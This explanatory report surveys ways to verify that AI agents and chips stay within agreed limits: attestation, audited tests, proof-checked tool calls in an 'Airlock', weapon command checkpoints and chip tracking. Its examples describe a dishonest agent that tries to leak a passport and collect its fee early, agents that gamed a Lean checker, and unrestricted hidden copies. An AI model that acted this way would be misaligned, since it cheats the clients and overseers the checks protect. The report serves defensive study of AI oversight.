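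AEGIS records which files the agent opens, which programs it starts, where it connects and how much data it moves. Every second it signs this record and sends it to a central verifier, which can slow the agent down, cut its access to files or stop it. The researchers ran four kinds of attack three times each on real hardware, and AEGIS detected all of them, typically after half a second. It raised no false alarms during 42 legitimate actions. Both tests were small, and the researchers designed the attacks themselves.

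During that half-second delay, the agent sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack, and 50 bytes is enough for a password. Checking ten times a second cut the delay to about 50 milliseconds but did not remove it, because AEGIS responds to a breach after it has begun. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the list of limits. For example, an agent that sends an outside email commits no violation if nobody has listed outside email as forbidden.

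Li and colleagues use the word "attestation" in a different sense. They assume that the defender runs the cluster, including the verifier and the software that collects the evidence. A client could use the system this way if it hosted the agent on its own machines. If the operator hosts the agent, it also controls the collecting software, so the client would first need proof that this software was running unaltered.

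### Attesting a test result

Attestation can also deal with an operator that tests one model and deploys another. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues describe a procedure in which the auditor loads its test and the developer loads its model into the same protected area. Neither can see what the other has supplied. The hardware signs a statement linking the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score, and the parties record it in a public log. When a customer later sends a question, the hardware checks that the model answering it is the one that was audited. The customer receives an attestation linking the answer to the model and its score.

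Keeping the test secret prevents the developer from preparing the model for its specific questions. The procedure also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. It doesn't improve the test, and an agent that passes every trial may still commit rare breaches. The operator could also add an email tool after the audit unless the attestation covered the agent's tools.

The prototype ran a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, at under two tokens a second, while an ordinary graphics processor ran the uncompressed model at 202. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected area, $2.61 on a similar processor without protection, and $0.12 on the graphics processor. Using a general-purpose processor instead of a graphics processor therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and protection roughly doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues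 expected that graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

Compression also lowered the model's score on a standard knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. For models too large for the protected area, Schnabl and colleagues would let a developer audit a compressed version and deploy the original, with an attestation that the compressed version came from the original. The two may still behave differently.

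### Mathematical proof instead of trusted hardware

A mathematical proof of which model produced an answer, like the kind Anthropic has proposed, requires no special hardware. The customer has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not a chip company. If the proof reveals nothing else, such as the model's parameters, it is a zero-knowledge proof, much like the warhead test that keeps the design secret.

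In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues described such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than trusted hardware. Pogorelec reported an overhead of 70 to 95 times for Anthropic's 2026 prototype, still far above the five times that Schnabl and colleagues expected for protected graphics processors. The 25–38% delay in Jin and colleagues' experiment is not a fair comparison, because their agent sent its questions to an outside model instead of running one in the protected area.

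A proof about a model shows that a certain input led to a certain output, perhaps a command to send an email. Other software then decides whether to carry out the command, and the proof doesn't cover that software. Nguyen and Husain mention a system called BAID that uses zero-knowledge proofs to show which program an agent is running, which comes closer to what the client needs. But the operator could still be running other programs as well, and neither these proofs nor hardware attestation can rule that out. The client can reduce this risk by giving its files or mail password only to the program it has checked.

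### Whom the client still has to trust

With hardware attestation, the client no longer has to take the operator's word for which code is running, but it has to trust other parties. The company that makes the hardware must have designed it properly and kept its signing keys safe. If the operator rents the machine, the client may also have to trust the cloud provider. In the experiments by Jin et al. and Schnabl et al., Amazon was both the hardware maker and the cloud provider.

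This is often a good exchange for the client. Amazon has far more to lose from a forged attestation than a small operator has from a false claim about email, and it usually has no interest in one client's files. The exchange helps much less if the operator is itself a cloud company that attests its own agents on its own hardware. A government might similarly hesitate to rely on chips designed by a rival state's companies.

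Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several companies, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. A forger would have to fake every attestation to fool a party that required them all. But the model and the test would be in several places, and a flaw in any one could expose them. For a client with confidential files, the added assurance might not be worth the greater risk of a leak.

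The client also has to trust the published code, or somebody who has examined it. In Jin and colleagues' system, this code includes the guardrail, a Linux kernel and general-purpose software libraries, and few clients could inspect all of it. Inspection is easier when clients have to trust less code. The Arm design that Abdollahi and colleagues used, for example, relies on about 27,000 lines of management firmware and removes the need to trust about 300,000 lines of other system software. When somebody finds a flaw, clients can reject any attestation that contains the hash of the faulty version.

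Researchers have also demonstrated physical attacks on trusted execution environments, which matters most when the operator has the machine in its own building.

### Could somebody forge the signature?

Anyone who could forge the hardware company's signature could produce a flawless attestation for a program that never ran. This possibility drew attention on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and did not mention signatures or attestation. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The announcement therefore does not show that anyone can forge today's attestations, but it leaves open the possibility that some signature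 methods are vulnerable.

Specialists have tried to infer more from an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published three days earlier. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that signatures based on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. He thinks a larger curve, P-384, might be adequate for now, and sees no new problem with the post-quantum signature standard. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident about what the advisory implies. The NSA had already recommended P-384 in earlier guidance, so its appearance in the new advisory is weak evidence of an attack on smaller curves. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, relays security expert Bruce Schneier's report that a reliable source told him one 256-bit curve, P-256, was broken. Schneier did not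 yet know the details.

The answer could differ between attestation systems. Nguyen and Husain's simulation signs its certificates with Ed25519, one of the 256-bit methods that worry Valsorda. The header of the sample attestation that Jin and colleagues print indicates a longer elliptic-curve signature, normally used with P-384. A client can ask which method protects each link between an attestation and the hardware company's main key. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes similar advice from the NSA that organisations should record the algorithms each system uses for signatures and certificates.

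An operator may be unable to replace a weak signing method on its own, because the signing key belongs to the hardware company. If someone broke the method, old attestations would also be in doubt, since a forger could backdate new ones. Clients could still rely on copies if they could show that they or a public log had saved them before the break.

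## Can outsiders check the path to an action instead of the agent?

Attestation can show which model an agent is running, but the model may still be hard to predict. A verifier doesn't need to predict it if it can inspect every route by which the agent could act, because whatever the agent decides to do, it has to use a route the verifier understands.

Computer security experts call this requirement "complete mediation", which means that every attempt to use a protected resource must pass a check. The verifier then has to find every route to the resource rather than understand billions of parameters. An agent with shell access may have many such routes.

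### A gate that requires proof

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes an unusually strict way to check the path to an action instead of the agent. In its scenario, a client hires an agent run by another company and cannot see how the agent makes its choices. The client and the company sign a contract in a formal language that a computer can interpret. The agent then works inside an "Airlock", a sandbox whose software both parties can read. The Airlock holds any money, documents and passwords the contract covers, and the agent can reach the outside world only through the tools the contract lists. The parties use remote attestation to confirm that the Airlock is running the agreed software, so anyone can host it.

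For each tool call, the agent has to supply a mathematical proof that the call cannot break the contract. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the call goes ahead; otherwise, the agent gets an error message and can correct the proof or try something else.

The design relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Ciliberto and colleagues use Lean, a system in which people and AI models write proofs that a program can check step by step. The agent finds the proof, and nobody has to trust the agent because the program checks its work. The idea goes back to "proof-carrying code" in the 1990s, when programmers supplied a program with a proof of its safety, and the recipient checked the proof before running the program.

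### The travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses, which must hold at every instant:

- The agent commits at most €2,000 for travel, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel that the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

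No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties agree in advance on an "expert", here an AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock records each rating, and a repeat request with the same hotel and evidence returns the same rating.

The Airlock also holds the passport and a €300 fee for the agency. When the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the fee without needing the family's approval. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

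Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with a rather dishonest agent:

| What the agent tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Refused, because the hotel has no rating |
| Have the Belvedere rated | The expert gives it 5 |
| Ask for a better rating | The rating is still 5 |
| Have the Aurora rated | The expert gives it 8 |
| Book the Aurora for one night at €900 | Booked |
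| Send the passport to an address from an email | Refused, because the address is not the consulate's |
| Claim the fee before the visa arrives | Refused |
| Claim the fee once the visa and all bookings are in place | The agency receives €300 |

The Airlock rejects those calls because the agent would have to prove something false to make them. It does not detect the commission or identify the email as a trick. This is an advantage over a monitor that looks for suspicious behaviour, because a cleverer trick would fail in the same way.

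### What the agent has to prove

The Airlock works out what the agent must prove for each call, which Ciliberto and colleagues name the call's obligation. It combines the contract's clauses, *C*, with what the agent can currently see and a model of the tool, *D*. The model lists every state that the call could lead to, including states partway through the call. The agent has to prove two things for every state that satisfies *C* and fits what it sees:

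1. *D* allows at least one state during the call.
2. Every state that *D* allows satisfies *C*.

Without the first condition, a call for which the model listed no possible states would automatically satisfy the second condition and could run without any guarantee about its effects.

Suppose the agent has committed €900 and wants to book a qualifying hotel for €500. The tool's model allows the total to rise by at most the price given in the request, so the agent needs to prove that

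900 + 500 ≤ 2,000

If the agent couldn't see the running total, it would have to prove the same thing for every total the contract permits. At a total of €2,000, any further booking would exceed the limit, so the Airlock would refuse every booking. Hiding information from an agent can therefore make permitted actions harder for it to take.

The Airlock writes the statement itself, which matters because an agent that could write its own might choose one that is easier to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues mention agents that exploited a Lean submission system by changing the notation so that a trivial proof passed.

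The situation can also change while the agent looks for a proof, because prices move and hotels cancel. The Airlock therefore runs a control routine between calls, which reads the current state and intervenes if the contract is at risk of being violated. Each request specifies how many of these control steps may pass before the call runs, and the proof must cover every state they could lead to. If more than that pass, the request expires.

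The paper's example of a budget for cloud computing shows why control is needed. Let *b* be the bill so far, *r* the hourly cost of the jobs now running, *h* the hours needed to shut them down, and *B* the budget. It isn't enough to require that *b* stay below *B*, because the bill keeps rising during a shutdown. The contract instead requires

*b* + *rh* ≤ *B*

If the budget is €1,000, the jobs cost €60 an hour and a shutdown takes half an hour, the agent can never spend the last €30, because the jobs could cost that much during a shutdown. Control can wait another hour before checking again only if the bill is at most €910, since the jobs could cost another €60 during the wait. If the bill is higher, it stops the jobs.

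### Why the guarantee covers every agent

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from when the contract starts until it closes, whatever the agent requests. The control routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses. Every later operation is either a control step, which the parties have shown in advance to preserve the clauses, or a call with a valid proof. If the clauses hold when an operation begins, they therefore hold throughout it and still hold when the next one begins.

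The argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its calls, so the theorem covers an agent that makes mistakes, a malicious agent, and an agent that a malicious email has taken over. If the agency switches to a new model, the family doesn't have to test it for breaches of these clauses.

The guarantee is that certain bad things never happen, which is the kind of guarantee Schneider showed a monitor can enforce. It doesn't ensure a successful trip. After spending €900 on the first night, the agent could spend the remaining €1,100 on the second and have nothing left for the third. The agent would have kept every clause, and the family would get its €300 fee back but still wouldn't have a complete trip.

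### What the parties still have to assume

The theorem has several assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's intentions. These are the ones most likely to matter in practice:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| **Isolation:** the agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has another copy of the passport and emails it from elsewhere |
| **Faithful models:** the tools do only what their models allow | A hotel charges a fee that the booking tool's model leaves out |
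| **A sound checker:** the program accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| **A contract that says what the parties mean** | The three hotels are in three different countries |

The Airlock must also run as designed, and its control routine must really preserve the clauses.

Proofs about individual calls protect the budget only if the agent is isolated, with the Airlock as its sole route to the money. If the agent could also pay merchants directly, the Airlock's records might show €900 when the family had spent €2,500. Adding direct payments to the tool models would not help, because the models would then allow a breach during any call, and the agent could never prove that a call was safe.

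If the agent's model runs on another company's computers, isolation also has to cover the connection to those computers. In the travel contract, the agent can have the passport sent but never sees its contents, so it cannot pass them on.

Faithful models depend partly on companies that have not signed the contract. For payments, the paper's method is to record a spending limit before sending the payment instruction, because the provider may charge the account as soon as the instruction arrives. For each instruction,

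amount charged ≤ limit sent to the provider ≤ limit recorded

The Airlock can guarantee that the recorded limits add up to no more than €2,000, but only the payment provider can guarantee that charges stay within those limits. If both guarantees hold, the charges total no more than €2,000. If the provider lets charges exceed a limit by 5%, the Airlock has to add 5% to the limit it records. Similarly, the Airlock can confirm that a booking confirmation is authentic but cannot make the hotel hold the room.

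The parties can reduce the risk of a faulty checker by requiring several independent checkers to accept each proof. They cannot test the last assumption as mechanically. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. They suggest that an AI system could look for useless trips that satisfy the clauses and show them to the family before it signs. A hotel might also write its description to get a higher rating from the model that scores it, and a proof that the rating is 8 doesn't show that the hotel deserves it.

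The definitions and proofs are available in Lean, but the paper reports no measurements of practical use, such as how often agents find the proofs in time or how much useful work they complete. The safety theorem doesn't guarantee any useful work, because an Airlock that refused every call would also satisfy it. Writing accurate models of hotels, banks and mail servers looks harder than finding the proofs, since AI systems have become very good at finding proofs and most of the ones here involve simple arithmetic.

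### Systems with fixed permission rules

Other systems restrict agents with rules written in advance. Ciliberto and colleagues discuss CaMeL, which separates an agent's planning from the untrusted material it reads and limits what its tools may do, and Progent, which enforces programmable rules about the agent's privileges. These systems also keep a misbehaving model within the rules. But they show only that each tool call obeys the rules. Whoever wrote the rules has to show separately that obeying them prevents the harm.

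It is easy to say that a self-driving car must not crash, but hard to list every situation in which braking or steering would cause a crash. A rule that misses one of these situations is unsafe, and one with a wide margin for error forbids many safe actions.

In the travel budget example, a rule that limits each night to €600 keeps three nights within €2,000, but it would also refuse a plan costing €900, €500 and €500, which totals only €1,900. The Airlock would allow that plan. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that any call permitted by a safe rule using the same information also passes the Airlock's test, so no such rule is more permissive.

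The comparison is a little unfair to fixed rules. A programmer could write the rule "the total so far plus this price must not exceed €2,000", which is just as permissive as the proof requirement. FORGE, another system the paper discusses, has rules that can depend on past actions. Proofs are more useful when nobody can write a simple rule that separates safe calls from unsafe ones.

A fixed rule is enough for the claim "Our agent cannot send email outside your company". The Airlock would make the agent prove that the recipient is on an approved list, but a simple mail filter can check that by itself.

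### When the client keeps the credentials

The client may be able to avoid the inspection by never giving the agent the means to act. The family could give the agent a payment card with a €2,000 limit and send the passport directly to the consulate. The bank would enforce the budget and the agent would have no passport to leak, so the family would need neither attestation nor proofs.

Custody of a resource has another advantage over isolating the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues note that isolation restricts only the agent, whereas custody restricts everyone who might use the resource. A card limit applies to the agent, the agency's other software and a dishonest employee. The same is true of the internal-only email account that a client can give an operator.

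But the client can withhold only what it controls, and it doesn't control the operator's own email accounts. The available access may also be too broad. For example, a card limit can cap spending but won't stop the agent from booking a bad hotel.

The client's control can also worry the other side. If the family holds the agency's fee, it could refuse to pay after the agent has done the work. The Airlock avoids this by holding the fee for both parties and releasing it on proof. A third party that both sides trust can do the same with passwords. Rival states, though, would have trouble finding one they both trust with the keys to their weapons.

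### Tracing the command to fire

Weapons inspectors face a similar problem if states agree that a drone may not use force unless a human decides. Reading all of the drone's software might show whether it complies, but no state is likely to allow that, and inspectors could not understand the AI parts anyway. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes that inspectors trace the commands instead.

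The states would divide the drone's systems into two kinds of zone. Inspectors could examine the hardware and software in a "verification zone", which would include the part that releases weapons. A "quarantine zone" would stay closed, and inspectors would assume that it contained AI. They would trace every instruction that the weapons system can accept. The drone would pass the inspection only if every instruction to fire came from a human through verification zones and none could come from a quarantine zone. The fuel system, for example, could remain secret as long as it couldn't fire a missile.

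A state can separate the zones physically, by not connecting them, or with software. For software separation, Mittelsteadt suggests a "verification checkpoint", a short program that all instructions to the weapons system must pass through. The checkpoint might let a navigation AI send a target's coordinates but block any command to fire. Inspectors would have to read only the checkpoint and the systems beyond it.

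The checkpoint resembles the Airlock, but the proposal is much less exact about isolation. Mittelsteadt would keep the drone's operating system closed to inspection because states guard it closely. An operating system can normally alter the programs it runs, so a closed one could rewrite the checkpoint or forge a human's instruction. The weapons system would need its own processor and software, both open to inspection, or some other protection that the main operating system cannot override.

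A checkpoint that tests for a password or a signal also cannot confirm that a human sent it. If a state gave an officer's password to an AI program, the checkpoint would accept the program's orders. Inspectors could trace the wires back to a button, which is harder for software to press, but they could not be sure who or what would press it in a war. It is easier for them to show that the weapon requires a certain input than that a person will decide whether to give it.

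Mittelsteadt acknowledges that few existing weapons divide neatly into zones. Sending every instruction through one point could slow a weapon down, and opening part of it to a rival could help the rival hack it. He expects states to introduce such designs gradually, as they replace old systems.

### Checking chips and later changes

If states refuse to show any software, inspectors could look for chips designed to run AI. Mittelsteadt suggests this as a quick first check, because a weapons system without such a chip, or a connection to one, is probably not under AI control. But ordinary processors can also run AI, though often more slowly, and they may be fast enough for a small drone. Manufacturers have since built AI circuits into many ordinary processors, so finding them in a weapons system reveals less about what it does. The check works best for large, fast systems that need a lot of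 computing power.

A state could also change the software as soon as the inspectors leave. To detect this, Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors keep a hash of the code they approved and compare it with a new hash at the next inspection. The hash doesn't reveal the code, so a state could even let inspectors record a hash of its closed systems. A device on the weapon could compute the hash from time to time and broadcast it.

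A matching hash shows that the approved code is still there, but not that the weapon is running it. A state could keep an untouched copy for the hashing device and run something else. Attestation could prevent this only if each state trusted the hardware in the other's weapons. Legitimate updates would also change the hash, so inspectors would have to examine the software again after each one or accept changes they hadn't seen.

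Mittelsteadt also suggests a sensor for the faint electromagnetic radiation that electronics give off. The sensor would learn a drone's normal patterns and alert inspectors to unfamiliar ones, without reading any code. In research funded by the US military, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. Detection would be harder on a drone in service, because ageing circuits change the signal, and power lines and radar jamming might too. If the sensor often raised false alarms, a cheating state could also dismiss a real alarm as another fault.

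### Pledges about nuclear weapons

In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) called this an important starting point and hoped that Trump and Xi would turn the principle into concrete measures.

They have since met twice, with modest results. At the White House in September 2026, Xi urged that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Both steps could help contain an accident, but they don't limit what either side's AI may do.

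In November, the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it is the American account. How strict the limit is depends largely on what "major" and "involved" mean, since a human who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute is involved. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

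Governments can give different accounts of such meetings. After Trump's visit to China in May, he said the two sides had "a very good understanding" about denuclearisation. China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Inspectors would find it difficult to check compliance with an agreement that the parties describe differently.

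### What could inspectors check?

In principle, inspectors could apply Mittelsteadt's method to nuclear launch equipment. They would treat the equipment that sends the final order as a verification zone and check that it accepts orders only from controls that people operate by hand. Software for early warning or war planning could stay closed to inspectors, provided that it had no connection through which it could send a launch order. A state might demonstrate these limits on a sample unit instead of admitting inspectors to a working command post, but the inspectors would then have to rely on the state's assurance that the working equipment was the same.

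Such an inspection would check that AI cannot launch a weapon by itself, but a launch by AI alone may not be the main danger. Shanahan argues that the greatest risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe. Suppose an AI system mistakenly reports incoming missiles, and a president with a few minutes to respond orders a launch. A human made the decision and the launch equipment worked as the inspectors had found it, but the AI that made the false report would have been in a closed zone.

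US nuclear forces already rely on AI. Their commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission, including the analysis of "vast data streams", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). A pledge to keep AI out of nuclear operations altogether would therefore require the United States to remove systems it already uses. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must turn the general principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

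Some safeguards might be specific enough to inspect. For example, a state could promise that no single AI system's warning can reach a president until a separate sensor has confirmed it. But inspectors would then have to trace information through the warning system as well as commands through the launch equipment. The state would have to shrink the area closed to inspectors and reveal more of what it most wants to hide.

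### Why states resist

The strongest reason for secrecy is that knowledge of a launch system could help an enemy disable it or forge its orders. A state that feared this might put its forces on higher alert, which would make everyone less safe. Missile inspectors could count covered warheads, but it is less obvious how a state could show that its launch system has no hidden connection without revealing most of the wiring.

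States also want the speed that AI offers. The July speech published by the Arms Control Association describes both the attraction of processing more information faster and the risk that this pace would undermine human oversight. A government that expects its rival to decide faster may be reluctant to slow its own systems, especially if it can't check whether the rival has done the same.

Leaders probably give up little by making the nuclear pledge, since most have their own reasons not to let a computer start a nuclear war. This makes the pledge easier to believe without inspection, but it also means the pledge may change little. Inspections would be expensive and intrusive, and they would mainly confirm what each side already expects of the other.

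The temptation to break a promise is greater with autonomous drones. A drone that needs a human's permission to fire can't do so if the enemy jams its radio link, while one that can decide for itself can keep fighting. Verification would therefore add more to a promise about drones. It might also be easier to arrange, because armies replace drones often and could build checkpoints into new models. But an inspector who traces every command in one drone learns about the others only if they have the same wiring and software.

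## How can outsiders rule out an unrestricted copy or a later change?

An operator that shows one agent is restricted may still be running an unrestricted copy, or may lift the restriction later. Either can take minutes, far less time than building another missile.

### When another copy matters

A client that is told "Our agent cannot send email outside your company" may not need to worry about other copies if it encrypts its files so that only the attested program can read them. The operator could still run unrestricted copies, but they would not have access to the files. To guard against later changes, the client can ask for a new attestation before sending each file. For files it has already sent, it has to check that the published code never passes the files or their key to another program.

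A rival needs a declaration that is correct and covers everything the other side runs. Suppose two software companies each promise not to let any of their agents email the other's customers. One company proves that its sales agent can't do so, but this gives its rival little assurance if the company also runs a second agent that can. In a disarmament game, a company has removed an action only when nothing it runs can take that action. The same is true of two states that agree not to use AI to attack each other's power grids.

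### Counting chips instead of copies

Nobody can search every disk in a country for copies of a program. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that states track computing power instead. A model fits on a small disk, but running it at scale takes thousands of specialised AI chips, which need buildings and a lot of electricity. If inspectors know where all the large collections of chips are and what each one did, a state would struggle to run large undeclared projects.

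The verifier has to confirm four things:

- The chips really did the work that their owner declared.
- The declared work followed the rules.
- Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

A cheater will look for the weakest of these checks. If the verifier would catch 90% of breaches of the first three kinds but only 20% of hidden data centres, the cheater will build a hidden data centre and have an 80% chance of avoiding detection.

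Inspectors can check for other work in known data centres by accounting for how the chips' time was used. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 equal about 280 chips running all month. That is far too few to train a leading model, but plenty to run an agent that sends email. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and don't promise to catch anything smaller.

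### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six "layers". Each could in principle cover all four points by itself, so a state that used several would have some protection if one failed.

| Layer | What it could detect | What the verifier learns | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Potentially all code and data, or only a test result | Early versions existed, but with serious security problems |
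| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | Samples of the traffic, or only the result of analysing them | The strongest versions needed redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Chips using more power or time than the declared work needs | Physical measurements, and results from re-running some of the work | Technical problems remained |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that a willing employee knows about | Reports on an agreed range of subjects | Nearly ready |
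| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and slips | Answers to agreed questions | Simple to start, but of uncertain reliability |
| National intelligence | Anything that spying, intercepts or hacking reveals | Whatever the agency manages to collect | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check |

Chips that keep signed records of their own work would give the clearest view of what they run, but the verifier would have to rely on hardware that the suspected cheater owns and may have designed. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this kind of security technology. Software updates can't fix every flaw in a chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

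Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security and attach them to existing chips. A network tap can also reveal very little about the traffic it monitors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and the time of all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. If the verifier later asks about a task, the owner has to show that the declared work matches the recorded hashes, so the owner can't invent a different history. The method doesn't detect undeclared data centres.

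The verifier uses sensors to measure the power the chips used and compares it with the power the declared work should have needed. It also re-runs random parts of that work on computers that both sides trust. The estimates are imprecise, so a small amount of undeclared work could go unnoticed. Researchers have begun to collect data for testing this approach. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the electric current in NVIDIA H200 chips, including some in which training is hidden among declared work for users.

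The methods that rely on people are the quickest to set up. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 712 to Gemini, so a secret project of that size would require many people to keep quiet. Under a whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially see what their employer had declared, meet verifiers in person and receive a reward for reporting a false entry. But one or two people can run an unrestricted agent, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to mean that fewer people know about larger projects too.

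### Finding chips that nobody declared

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, but a developer can spread a training run across many small sites.

Inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. They wouldn't need to see the models or data.

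Later, outsiders could check a chip's approximate location remotely by timing its reply to a signal. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal must travel both ways. The check reveals little else, but anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering first.

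An inventory also has to account for missing chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a government that reports some chips lost and then uses them in a secret data centre. The excuse is plausible if a few chips actually go missing every year. One remedy is to make chips that need periodic licence renewals to keep working, so that the authorities can refuse to renew the licences of missing chips.

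Secret data centres are hard to rule out. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), outsiders can detect most sites with the power of at least 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips if the owner doesn't try to hide them. If the owner does try, outsiders can't rule out sites with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 of these chips. A state might try building a data centre under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images could reveal such a site. Baker and colleagues add that few companies have experience of building one, so the state might have to tell an outside company about it.

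### Why small models and open weights escape

Random checks are also bad at finding small numbers of chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in every thousand newly made security devices for AI chips. If somebody has tampered with *n* devices, the chance that the tests include at least one of them is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 1,000 devices, this is 63%. For eight, it is 0.8%, and a single server with eight AI chips can run a capable agent.

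Smaller models can run on the graphics cards in ordinary computers. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt these cards from the controls, partly because recalling the ones already sold would be impractical. They argue that the exemption is acceptable if the most powerful models stay on monitored chips. That is reasonable for an agreement about those models, but it doesn't help with an agent that only needs to write emails, because a smaller model on an exempt card could do that.

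Openly released weights make the problem worse. Anyone who downloads a model's weights (its parameters) can run the model or retrain it without its original restrictions. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, no inspector could have tracked down every copy. Microsoft, Amazon and others added the model to their services within days or weeks, as Dodge and Hochberg recount in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026).

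Some proposed limits are meant to stop training and would still let an unrestricted agent run. For example, Scher and Thiergart favor connecting 128 chips closely to each other but giving them only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry the text that users send and receive, including an agent's emails, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together.

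Containment is more promising for a powerful model whose weights are still secret. The developer could keep the weights in one secure data centre and let monitors watch how it used them. It could also encrypt them so that only approved chips could read them. Either method could limit unrestricted copies, but only if nobody had already stolen or published the weights.

Containment would not help the two software companies, because any current model can write an email. They would probably do better to agree on a penalty and wait for evidence of a breach. A customer who gets a sales email from the wrong company can forward it to the other one, so nobody has to inspect a data centre to detect a breach.

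### Locking a rule for a fixed term

An attestation shows which program is running now, but the operator can replace that program a minute later. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could also show what an operator will be unable to do until a certain date. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, which checks what goes in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also disable the AI chip. In 2025 this was still a proposal, and its designers expected that making it secure enough could take several years.

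One use of this hardware is a "binding commitment", which would work as follows:

1. The owner chooses a rule and an end date.
2. The guarantee processor enforces the rule and refuses to remove it before that date, even for the owner.
3. It signs a statement of the rule and the date, which other parties can check.
4. The owner renews the commitment some time before it expires.

If two rivals agree to renew a restriction early, a missed renewal warns the other side that it may end. Suppose they lock their chips for 90 days and agree to renew whenever 30 days remain. If one hasn't renewed by day 60, the other knows that the restriction may end in 30 days. This warning is useful only if 30 days is long enough for the other side to restore whatever it gave up. If it needs 45 days, they should renew with at least 45 days remaining. Nitze applied a similar test to the INF Treaty, which was whether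 there would be enough warning to respond before the other side could benefit.

Neither rival will want to lock its chips first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns locking batches of devices, much as Deng and Conitzer's players take turns lowering their caps. The last batch poses the same problem as a known last cut, because the side that locks it gets nothing in return. Repeated renewals may help, since each side can refuse to renew if the other hasn't finished.

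A lock can enforce only rules that the device can check. It could limit the size of a training run or allow only approved programs, but it can't check what other software does with the text that leaves the chip. An operator could support the email claim by locking its chips to a published program that sends every message through a mail filter, but the operator could still run another agent on chips without the lock.

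### Updates, overrides and mistakes

A lock that nobody can open also prevents anyone from fixing mistakes in the restrictions. If the mail filter doesn't cover calendar invitations, that gap remains until the lock expires, and if the filter blocks the client's new subsidiary, the agent is useless there until then.

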